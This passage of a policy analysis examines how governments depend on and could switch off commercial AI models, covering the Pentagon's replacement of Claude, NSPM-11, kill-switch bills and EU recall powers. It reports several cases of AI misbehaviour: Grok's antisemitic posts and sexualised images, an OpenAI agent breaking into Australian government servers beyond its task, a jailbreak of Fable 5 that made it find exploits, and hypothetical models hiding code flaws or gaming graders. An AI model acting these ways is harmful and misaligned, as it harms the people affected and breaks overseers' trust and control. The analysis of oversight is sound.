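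Google gave up more control. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* quotes a clause that denies the company any right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, dismissed the limits as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

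These terms affect how useful each company is as a backup, because a replacement has to be allowed to do the same work. The NSA could not switch to OpenAI's models in an emergency unless a later agreement has changed OpenAI's terms. A government that wants interchangeable suppliers therefore has a reason to prefer those that place the fewest limits on use.

Of the eight companies, only OpenAI, Google and xAI were established suppliers of the kind of model that could replace Claude. Michael described Microsoft and AWS as infrastructure companies, and Oracle also mainly hosts other companies' models. Breaking Defense reported that some of the eight were still finalising their contracts on the day of the announcement. The Pentagon did not say when their models would be ready for use.

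### What does replacing a model involve?

Swapping one model for another takes minutes, as Scientific American reported, but the work around the swap takes much longer. Before the ban, sources in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) expected the military to need at least three months to get a comparable tool back on its classified networks. In Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters reprint, Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. About seven months after the ban, a Pentagon official said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

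A second supplier already in place can shorten each step, but by very different amounts:

1. Officials check that the new model is secure and approve it for the network. A supplier that already has approval saves this wait, though new versions need testing too. Approval dates can also slip. Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, reported a launch date that the Pentagon missed by about eight weeks.
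2. Engineers connect the model to the customer's data. Defense One's sources said operators would have to reconfigure what they fed into the models and re-examine how they shared data with intelligence agencies in real time. A second supplier saves this work only if engineers have already connected it to the same software.
3. Developers rewrite instructions and workflows. Maven had many that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. A second supplier helps if someone has kept a working version for its model as well.
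4. Staff test whether the new model's answers are good enough for the job. They can do most of this in advance, but have to repeat it when the model or the task changes.
5. Users learn the new model's mistakes. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies people's tendency to trust machines too much, worries that they will keep checking for Claude's errors while the replacement makes different ones. Only regular use of both models prevents this.

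An approved supplier that nobody uses therefore saves little more than the first step. To save the rest, an office has to keep both models in regular use, which takes time even when nothing goes wrong. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that GenAI.mil had deployed more than 60,000 agents (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). If each agent took an hour to test on a second company's model, and that company released four versions a year, testing every agent on every version would take 240,000 hours a year, or about 130 full-time staff. Many of those agents are probably trivial, so a sensible office would test only the ones it couldn't do without.

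Good software design can reduce the work of switching models. In one common method, retrieval-augmented generation, the customer's documents stay in a secure library, and the software sends the relevant passages to the model along with the user's question. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, explains that this protects secrets because the model never has to learn them in training. The method also makes the model easier to replace, since a new one can read from the same library. If the government instead trains a company's model further on classified data, it has to repeat that training whenever it switches.

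### How did the replacements perform?

The Pentagon began comparing models in early March, three days after Hegseth's announcement. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, describes a trial with 25 "power users" across five regional commands. They tried models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from Maven. An unnamed senior official said the models answered the same prompts differently, and that staff got the best results by adapting prompts to each model.

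The official also said, without giving scores or rankings, that some users had expected to prefer Claude but resisted the alternatives less than the Pentagon had feared. A trial of 25 people outside Maven could show which models they liked, but not whether Maven would work as well after the change.

Other users were less happy. An IT contractor told Reuters in March that Claude was "the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. One official said staff had gone back to Microsoft Excel for some searches of large datasets that Claude used to do. Developers were losing agents they had built, and some people were deliberately slow to switch. By September, Michael was saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT.

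Both accounts may be accurate, because the models improved over those six months and staff had time to adapt. Reuters' sources were also speaking during the most frustrating part of the change. The Marine Corps seems to have had less trouble, perhaps because it depended on Claude less than the commands fighting Iran did. Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, quote a colonel who said on 20 March that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven.

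### What remains after losing one provider, or all three?

Suppose an intelligence office produces 300 reports a day, divided equally among three providers' models. Without any models, its staff could write 60 a day, or 20 of each provider's 100. If the office loses one provider, it can still produce 200 reports with the other two, and its staff can write 20 by hand.

| Situation | Reports on the first day | Reports after moving the work |
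|---|---|---|
| All three providers available | 300 | 300 |
| One lost, others have room for its work | 220 | 300 |
| One lost, others are already full | 220 | 220 |
| All three lost | 60 | 60 |
| Office had only one provider and lost it | 60 | 60 until a replacement is ready |

Losing one provider does much less damage when an office has three, especially if the other two have spare capacity. To restore full output, each would have to handle 150 reports instead of 100. If the office loses all three, it is no better off than if it had lost its only provider. Its output then depends on how many reports staff can still write themselves, and buying another model doesn't increase that number. Having backups might even make managers more willing to let staff lose the skill of writing reports.

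The chance of losing all three providers depends on whether they fail for separate reasons. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being withdrawn in a given year, independently of the others. The office then has about a 14% chance of losing at least one, compared with 5% for a single provider, so it will face small disruptions more often. Its chance of losing all three is only 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. But if there is also a 1% chance of a fault that forces all three out together, the risk of losing all three is about 80 times higher, and adding a fourth provider would barely change it.

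### Could every provider have the same fault?

Some faults would affect only one company, such as a security breach, a bankruptcy or a mistake in training one model. Buying from several suppliers is a good defence against these faults, and it also makes some faults easier to find. An office can give the same task to two models and investigate when the answers disagree.

Other faults could come from methods that most companies use. They train models to predict text, much of which is the same from company to company, and then reward them for answers that people or automated graders approve of. A model could learn to satisfy the graders without adopting the aims its makers intended. If researchers found that one company's model had done this and that the usual tests had missed it, officials would have good reason to suspect other companies' models. Comparing the models might not reveal the fault,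 because they could all be behaving well only to satisfy graders.

The Pentagon's test users got different answers from different models, but this is weak evidence that the models don't share deeper faults. Nobody fully understands how any of these models works, including ChatGPT, which replaced Claude.

A shutdown order could also cover every model above a certain level of capability, whoever made it. The three companies compete to offer the best model, so their newest versions would probably all be above the limit. Older versions might still be legal. If the intelligence office could produce 180 reports a day with them, it would lose 40% of its output rather than 80%. But someone would need to have kept the older models installed, approved and connected, which is separate from signing up more companies. The older models also would not help if they had the same fault.

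### Palantir, the cloud and the chips

Commanders use most of these models through other companies' products. Palantir says its software works with any company's model, which makes it easier for the Pentagon to leave OpenAI or Google but does not help it leave Palantir. Stanley told Congress that Palantir's Maven system had more than 50,000 users, and that the number had quadrupled during the Iran war.

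Maven has also replaced the systems that staff might have gone back to. In September, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quoted the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" of them. If the Pentagon lost Maven, three language models could not do the work of those older systems.

Some staff have another way to reach the models. Ask Sage, the company that protested against GSA's $1 deals, sells an interface that lets users query several approved models and their own restricted data. German reported in April that 14,000 teams across 27 agencies were using it. The interface could keep a lot of office and analytical work going, but nothing suggests it could replace Maven for targeting.

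Cloud hosting is less concentrated than it was. AWS hosted Claude on classified networks under the 2024 arrangement with Palantir, whereas the May agreements also include Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Oracle advertises its service as "without vendor lock-in". The Pentagon will benefit only if its applications can run on more than one company's cloud, which an office can't know until it has tried moving them.

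One attack could cut off service from two providers with servers in the same region, even if they share no software. Stanley told Congress that Iran had aimed drones and missiles at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war.

A chip shortage would mainly limit how much extra work a backup provider could take on, since it would not stop a model that was already running. In the example above, the remaining providers can handle 50% more work only if the chips for it are already installed. Google makes its own AI chips, but many other companies depend on Nvidia's, and US intelligence agencies were short of the Nvidia chips they needed for the newest models.

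### Could the government run its own models?

Reports in March that the Pentagon was developing its own alternatives to Claude relied on remarks by Stanley. According to eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*, he said the department was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs [large language models] into the appropriate government-owned environments". This most naturally means putting several models on government-owned computers. It doesn't show that the government was training its own model, and the agreements that followed were with commercial companies.

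By May the Pentagon had a plan for training models on its own sites. Stanley described an "AI Arsenal" with three tiers of computing centres. The largest would each use at least 100 megawatts and train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data. Regional centres of at least 10 megawatts would adapt models to local needs, such as understanding dialects in intercepted communications. Portable units of up to one megawatt would run in the field, even without a network connection.

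Owning the computers would protect the Pentagon from a cloud company that withdrew its service. The department might still depend on AI companies, because Stanley also said it should use commercial innovation rather than compete with it. By his figures, private companies spent more than $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, so the government would struggle to match their models alone. The Pentagon plans to use industry's existing computing capacity while it builds its centres. Stanley gave no date for the first model and said new infrastructure normally takes three to five years.

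Open-weight models are a quicker option. Their developers publish the trained model, so a customer can keep a copy and run it without the developer's help, even if the developer closes. Michael called open source "a new effort" at the department when he announced the May agreements. He was probably referring to Nvidia and Reflection, which both work on open models.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, and most of them are Chinese, so the Pentagon is unlikely to trust them with secrets. American open-weight models may be further behind. The lag might hardly matter for summarising documents, since a model nine months behind could still be about as good as the one the military was using when the Iran war began. But an older model could be nearly useless for finding software flaws, the task for which the NSA insisted on Mythos, if an opponent has a newer one.

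A weaker model might also fall below the limit in a capability-based shutdown order, so the government could legally keep it running. But companies train open-weight models in much the same way as closed ones. If officials ordered a shutdown because of a fault in those methods, the government would have to replace the open models too, with older kinds of software or people who still knew how to do the work.

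## Who has the power to switch a government's AI off?

Even a government with good backups needs someone who can turn off a dangerous model. That requires both access to the machines and the legal authority to shut the model down, which different people often hold. An Anthropic engineer might know that a model is faulty but have no access to the classified network where it runs. The president can order every federal agency to stop using the same model but has no clear power to make a bank stop.

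### What NSPM-11 asks of providers

A provider can generally withdraw its ordinary commercial products at short notice. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every user, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June, aims to take the power to switch off AI away from companies that supply the military and intelligence agencies. Section 2(c) directs the agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that staff depend on for their missions. Agencies can do this through contracts "or other means", which could include running the model on machines the company cannot access. The memorandum's term for a company, "commercial entity", is broad enough to cover Palantir and the cloud companies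 as well as the model's maker.

The text is ambiguous about what the government may approve. The words "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" come directly after "materially modify". If they apply only to modifications, a provider should have no ability to disable the system, even with permission. If they apply to everything on the list, the provider can disable it once the government agrees. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) supports the more permissive reading, since it describes a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval".

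The clause covers only systems that people "depend on for their missions". That almost certainly includes Maven, but probably not a chatbot for travel forms. A provider therefore loses the power to withdraw its model where the government relies on it most.

Suppose a provider discovers that its newest model has been hiding flaws in the code it writes. Within hours, it can cut off the public, its business customers and most civilian agencies. It cannot reach the Pentagon's copy on a classified network, so it has to ask the Pentagon to shut that copy off and wait for it to act. If the model also runs for the military in the provider's own cloud, an engineer may be able to stop it there, but under NSPM-11 the company should first get approval. The military could therefore be the last customer still using a model that its maker considers dangerous.

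Smaller safety changes could cause the same difficulty. OpenAI's February agreement with the Pentagon leaves the company in control of the safety software around its model. If an update made the model refuse more requests, OpenAI might consider it a sensible precaution, while an officer whose request it refused might consider the system "degraded". The clause does not stop a provider from withholding its next model, because nobody depends on it yet.

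The memorandum directs agencies and does not bind companies directly. In a 2026 note to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, the law firm Crowell & Moring says it expects the memorandum's policies to become requirements in government contracts. How much freedom a provider keeps will therefore depend on contract wording that is mostly secret.

### Does the memorandum allow emergency safety changes?

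The published text of NSPM-11 has no exception for emergencies. It does not specify which official can approve a change, when an answer is due, or what happens if the provider and the agency disagree about the danger.

Some of the memorandum's wording could support an exception. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", but it doesn't say who should have that ability. It also defines "AI incident response" to include fixing technical malfunctions, but never uses the term again. An earlier draft may have had a section on incidents, or the term may appear in the classified annex, which was due by 3 September.

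An agency could also solve the problem in its contracts without breaching the requirement for government approval, at least on the more permissive reading. It could approve certain changes in advance, such as a return to the previous version if the provider reports a serious fault. It could also promise to answer any safety request within a few hours. The president could add an exception to the memorandum without a vote in Congress, because it is his own instruction.

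There is a good case for the clause. A provider that finds a fault doesn't know what its customer is doing at that moment. Soldiers may be relying on the model to track incoming missiles, and a slightly unreliable system may be much safer than none. The alarm could also be false, or a company could describe a policy dispute as a safety problem. Emil Michael worried about losing Claude during a raid, and the White House made the same argument when it promised that defenders could rely on AI "when it matters most".

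Security is another reason, and the clause mentions adversaries alongside companies. If a provider can disable a military system remotely, a spy who breaks into the provider may be able to do it too. An off-switch that exists only inside the Pentagon is much harder for an enemy to reach.

These are strong reasons for the government to hold the switch. They don't explain why the public rules give officials no guidance on when to use it, or why the customer alone should decide. The officials who approve a withdrawal will usually work for the department that loses the tool.

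### Several vendors, ended contracts and waivers

Section 4(a) of NSPM-11 instructs agencies to take on models "from multiple vendors" but doesn't specify how many vendors an agency needs. Its stated aim is to give national security staff models as good as those available to the public, so an agency could comply by having a fast purchasing process, even if it used a single model for nearly all of its work.

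Under Section 3(b), officials must direct agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, which include the approval rule. The requirement applies as far as the law allows and covers contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. A single emergency withdrawal probably wouldn't amount to a pattern, but a cautious provider that pulled its models without permission two or three times could lose all its national security business. That gives it a financial reason to ask first, and perhaps to play down a fault it isn't sure about.

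Agency heads can grant waivers to keep using such a company for up to a year, and reporters have linked this kind of exception to Mythos. Acceptable reasons include "operational imperatives", testing, sharing threat intelligence and other mission-critical work. The agency must reduce the risks and monitor the supplier more closely. Its head must report the waiver in writing to the president's national security and science advisers, but can do so up to 30 days after granting it. The text the White House published sets no limit on renewals.

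The waivers apply only to the rule on ending contracts, so an agency can get one to keep a provider that has broken the rules, but they don't help a provider that wants to change its own model. The text also has no exception for a provider that wants to withdraw a dangerous product.

### The agency and the president

Nothing in NSPM-11 stops the government from switching off its own systems. A commander can stop using a model, and an agency's technology chief can block it on the network. These officials have the best access to the machines and see the model's mistakes most directly. But they also have to meet their deadlines without the model, and their authority covers only their own agency.

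The president can give the same order to the whole executive branch, as Trump did in February. But he was acting as the head of a very large customer, and everyone else could keep using Claude.

### Could Washington close a model to everyone?

To stop a provider from serving private customers as well, American officials would need authority over its business. No federal law clearly gives them that authority when the reason is that a model is dangerous. They would have to use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes:

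| Existing power | Who would use it | What it could stop | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | President, agencies | The government's own use | Private customers keep the model |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Access by foreigners | Americans can keep it if the provider can tell them apart |
| Consumer protection law | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Officials must prove such a practice, which takes time |
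| Wartime powers in the Communications Act of 1934 | President | "Stations for wire communication" | Nobody has tested whether these include an AI data centre |
| Injunction (a judge's order to act or to stop) | State or federal court | Whatever conduct the judge finds unlawful | Someone has to sue and show a legal wrong |

The FTC has already ordered a company to destroy AI models, though on a small scale. In 2021 it accused Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, of misleading users about facial recognition. The settlement order required Everalbum to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A frontier provider that had been honest about its model's dangers would be harder to accuse of deception.

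If a president closed an AI company without a law authorizing it, the company's lawyers would probably cite a 1952 Supreme Court case. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he said would leave troops short of weapons, and the Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so without Congress. The government could argue that an AI model out of control is a more sudden danger than a steel strike, but it's hard to predict how judges would respond.

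The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, is a poor fit because its main purpose is to make companies supply things.

Export controls have come closest to a shutdown in practice. By Anthropic's account, the Commerce Department imposed the June 2026 controls after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, Roll Call reported.

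So officials used a law meant to keep technology from foreigners to take two leading commercial models out of service briefly, apparently in response to a safety finding. This may not work as well again, because a provider that had since learned to verify nationality could cut off foreigners and leave the models running for everyone in the United States. That would help little if the models themselves were dangerous.

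### Bills that would create a clear power

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would fill this gap. It would require the most powerful models to have a kill switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Companies could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking the switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

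The bill gives the power to a department that is not the military's main buyer of AI, which could make an order easier to issue. Lieu and Moran want companies to be able to shut their models down, which seems to conflict with the president's instruction in NSPM-11 that national security agencies make sure companies can't disable the systems they depend on. A law would override the memorandum, but CISA might exempt military systems when it wrote the rules. An order to the company also wouldn't stop a copy the company can't reach, so the Pentagon would have to switch that copy off itself.

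In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if one senator objects (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026). The failure doesn't show how a majority would have voted.

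### Could a judge do it?

A court can act without a new law, but only after someone brings a case. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court in Highlands County to halt OpenAI's development of new models, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). He argued that the company was unable to regulate its own technology properly (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026).

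An order to stop development would leave existing versions of ChatGPT running. If a state judge tried to shut down a model that federal agencies were using, the Justice Department would probably object that a state cannot interfere with federal operations. Courts can also restore access to a model, as the California court did for civilian agencies in March when it blocked Trump's order. Any shutdown order in the United States would probably face a similar lawsuit within days. A judge with little technical knowledge might then have to decide whether the danger was real while the provider lost money.

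### The White House accord and Amodei's proposal

In the absence of a law, the Trump administration has relied on promises. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

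1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use.
2. A team inside the company checks that those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. An auditor who found a dangerous model would report to the company's board, which could withdraw the model. The accord doesn't give the government any power to withdraw it if the board refuses.

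In early December, the companies agreed with a White House task force to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by the end of January. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon is one of its vice chairs. Both know the technology's uses well, but they also represent two of its most important customers. If an auditor's findings pointed to a shutdown, Clayton and Michael would be judging the safety of models that their own organisations use.

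In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Dario Amodei (2026) proposes that Congress go further and pass a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. The law would also let the government block risky training, and it would require companies to wait before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

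Blocking a model during training avoids much of the problem of dependence because analysts don't yet rely on the model. Officials would give up an expected improvement instead of a tool already in use. However, the power to block training would be of little help with a fault that appeared a year after release.

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also argued that the government should be able to "block or deter the deployment" of models with a significant risk of causing catastrophe, without gaining overly broad regulatory power. Anthropic has an interest in rules that would slow its competitors as well as itself, but companies rarely ask for laws that could keep their own products off the market.

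### Europe's power to recall a model

The European Union's AI Act covers models already in use. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems. A withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while a recall also covers existing customers, by having the system returned, taken out of service or disabled.

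Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that doesn't comply with its request up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in sales could be fined up to $1.5 billion. A company might accept that fine for a very profitable model, though it would also be openly defying the EU.

The Commission can ask for a recall where it is "necessary and appropriate". The Act sets a stricter test for ordering a reduction in a model's risks, requiring an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a danger across the EU. It would be odd for recall to have the weaker test, since Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes it as the most extreme measure available.

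These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the obligations they enforce. The European Commission said its AI Office, which supervises these models, would still try technical talks with providers first. If a provider offers to fix a problem during formal talks, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. That should work well for a weak safeguard that engineers can repair over a month, but if a model were already causing serious harm, the Commission would have to skip steps it normally prefers.

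The EU AI Act mostly does not cover European armed forces. It exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", in the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms the exemption.

The word "exclusively" is open to dispute. A targeting system is clearly exempt, but a defence ministry's office chatbot may be the same product that banks and schools use. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security, which the Act excludes, is hard to separate in practice from public security, which includes much ordinary police work.

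The exclusion also refers to AI systems, while Article 93 refers to models. One general-purpose model could run both a hospital's records software and an army's planning tool. If the Commission recalled the model, the hospital would lose it. The army could argue that it may keep its copy because its planning tool is exempt, and the Act doesn't clearly settle the question. Military users might keep a model that everyone else had lost, as in the American case.

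### When the provider belongs to another country

A government that buys AI from abroad can be cut off by the provider's home government for reasons unrelated to the model's safety or the customer's conduct under its contract. An American agency buying from an American provider doesn't have to worry about a foreign government doing this.

The International Criminal Court in The Hague has faced the risk of US sanctions cutting off its ordinary office software. In February 2025, Trump ordered sanctions against the court over its investigations of American and Israeli officials, and the US government sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court as a whole. In October, the German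 newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, an open-source package from Zendis, a company that the German government owns.

Microsoft and the court's staff gave different impressions of who was responsible for Khan losing his account, but the answer hardly matters to a foreign customer. American companies have to obey American sanctions, so a decision in Washington could affect the email of a court that the United States has never joined. The court responded by moving to software it could keep running without an American company's consent.

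The same move would be harder with AI. Email and word processing change slowly, and open-source versions can do nearly everything an office needs. A government that replaced a leading American model with an open-weight one would probably have to choose between a Chinese model and a weaker one from elsewhere.

The US export controls of June 2026 cut off allied governments too, showing that a government can lose access to frontier AI because of another country's decision. A foreign ministry using Fable 5 for urgent work would have had no vote on that decision and no American court order of its own to rely on.

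Foreign governments have much less power to switch off the AI that the US government uses. The European Commission can have a model removed from the European market, but it can't stop the Pentagon or an American company from using that model in the United States. A European government that believed an American model was dangerous to the whole world would have to persuade Washington, the model's most powerful customer, to switch it off.

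## How have governments reacted when a provider's AI caused harm?

A foreign government can block an American model at home, fine the company or stop buying from it, but it can't switch the model off everywhere. Several governments had reason to consider these steps after xAI's Grok posted antisemitic messages and made sexualised images of real people, and after OpenAI's agents broke into government websites. The United States was a customer of both companies and was buying more from each at the time. Australia bought a little from OpenAI. The countries that blocked Grok had no publicly reported contracts with xAI.

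### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, after a software update, xAI's Grok began posting racist comments on X, Elon Musk's social network. It praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Six days later the Pentagon announced its agreement with xAI, and the company said every federal agency could now buy its products through GSA. In the replies quoted in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025), neither the Defense Department nor GSA mentioned the posts. A Defense Department representative was "excited to work" with xAI and the other winners, and GSA said it welcomed all American companies that kept to its terms.

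The Pentagon was only starting to buy Grok, so it could not yet have depended on it. It could have cancelled with little loss, because it had committed just $2 million and three other companies had agreements for the same kind of work. Officials had probably chosen the four companies before the posts appeared, and they may have thought a chatbot's behaviour on social media had little to do with a military prototype.

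Political favouritism is a possible explanation, although SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon aims to bolster national security with major investments* (2025) pointed out that Trump had been threatening Musk only two weeks earlier. But Musk still had friends in Washington. Mathews mentions Katie Miller, who had gone to work for Musk and was promoting Grok to the government while her husband was Trump's deputy chief of staff.

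GSA seems to have hesitated more than the Pentagon did. Wired reported in August 2025 that the agency had planned to include xAI in its first OneGov AI deals but dropped the company after the posts. Later that month, Wired reported that the White House had told GSA to put Grok back on sale. The offer of Grok for $0.42 followed in September. If those reports are right, an American customer did pull back after a safety failure, but it reversed course because the White House told it to, and nobody suggested that GSA's staff couldn't work without Grok.

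Within a day, on 9 July, a Turkish court blocked some posts by xAI's chatbot Grok for insulting President Erdoğan, not for praising Hitler. Poland's digital affairs minister said he would report xAI to the European Commission.

### The sexualised images

Around the end of December 2025, X users started asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and sometimes of children, to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines followed within a week. All three had restored access by 1 February, after the company promised changes.

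Other governments investigated but left Grok running. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January, California's attorney general began an investigation on 14 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January.

The Pentagon went ahead with its plans for Grok. It had announced on 22 December that Grok would join GenAI.mil early in the new year. On 12 January, the day after Malaysia's block, Hegseth said in a speech at SpaceX's Texas site that Grok would go live inside the department later that month. It did not reach GenAI.mil until 31 August. The images might have contributed to the delay, but the Pentagon's security checks are a likelier cause, because ChatGPT was also late and arrived on the same day.

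Hegseth gave this speech shortly after the Maduro raid, when Emil Michael was becoming alarmed about the Pentagon's reliance on Claude. Fear of depending on one supplier may have made officials more willing to overlook another's faults. But the December announcement shows that the Pentagon wanted Grok before the raid, so this fear could at most have added urgency.

Indonesia and Malaysia could block Grok with little disruption because people there could switch to another chatbot. Both countries also have strict laws against pornography, and their officials can order internet companies to block a site, a power that federal officials in the United States mostly lack.

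### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare statistics website of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent had first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian health body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

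The agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

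It took 92 days for the news to reach the prime minister's office:

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia kept for security tips from the public, and staff didn't notice it for almost 36 hours. Kwon said OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts, and conceded that it should have told those affected much sooner. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. A government can't suspend a provider over an incident it doesn't know about, and Australia relied on OpenAI to report this one.

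By early October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. It had also told more than 100 organisations around the world about security incidents in which agents did things their users had not intended. The company was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more incidents.

### Did Australia stop using OpenAI's products?

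Australia does not appear to have suspended any of its own use, though it had relatively little to suspend. OpenAI won its first federal contract, a one-year, A$50,000 deal with the Treasury, in June 2025, and a second small one that October after being the only company invited to bid (Startup Daily's *OpenAI just won a 2nd Australian government contract* (2025)). The Department of Home Affairs had also assessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's products as suitable for routine official information, according to iTnews' *Gov reveals AI plan as Home Affairs pursues industry briefings*.

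The Australian government had also planned for a choice of suppliers. *Tools*, a page of its plan for AI in the public service, describes GovAI, a platform meant to prevent lock-in by letting agencies choose among models without negotiating with each company. GovAI includes an Australian-hosted copy of OpenAI's GPT models. iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more* lists Anthropic and the French company Mistral among the other suppliers. Anthropic told the inquiry it had looked for similar break-ins to Australian government systems by its own models and found none, so agencies unhappy with OpenAI had an obvious alternative.

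Suspending ChatGPT would mainly have punished OpenAI. It would not have made Australian websites any safer, because the agent that broke in was running on OpenAI's systems and had no connection to Treasury employees' accounts or the models on GovAI.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, publicly criticised OpenAI on 24 September, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Within days, the government ordered departments to review the security of their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help strengthen the country's cyber defences.

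The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* then recommended working more closely with OpenAI. It called the first disclosure inadequate but said the company had been constructive since. It advised the government to work with OpenAI's Australian taskforce and to consider staff exchanges with AI developers, because developers know the most about what their models can do. It also called for more AI companies to do research and training in Australia, to give the government more leverage over them.

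A company with laboratories and data centres in Sydney has more to lose if it defies Australian law, but the government also risks losing jobs and investment if it punishes the company. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that the breach had increased scrutiny of data centre approvals and technology relations with the United States.

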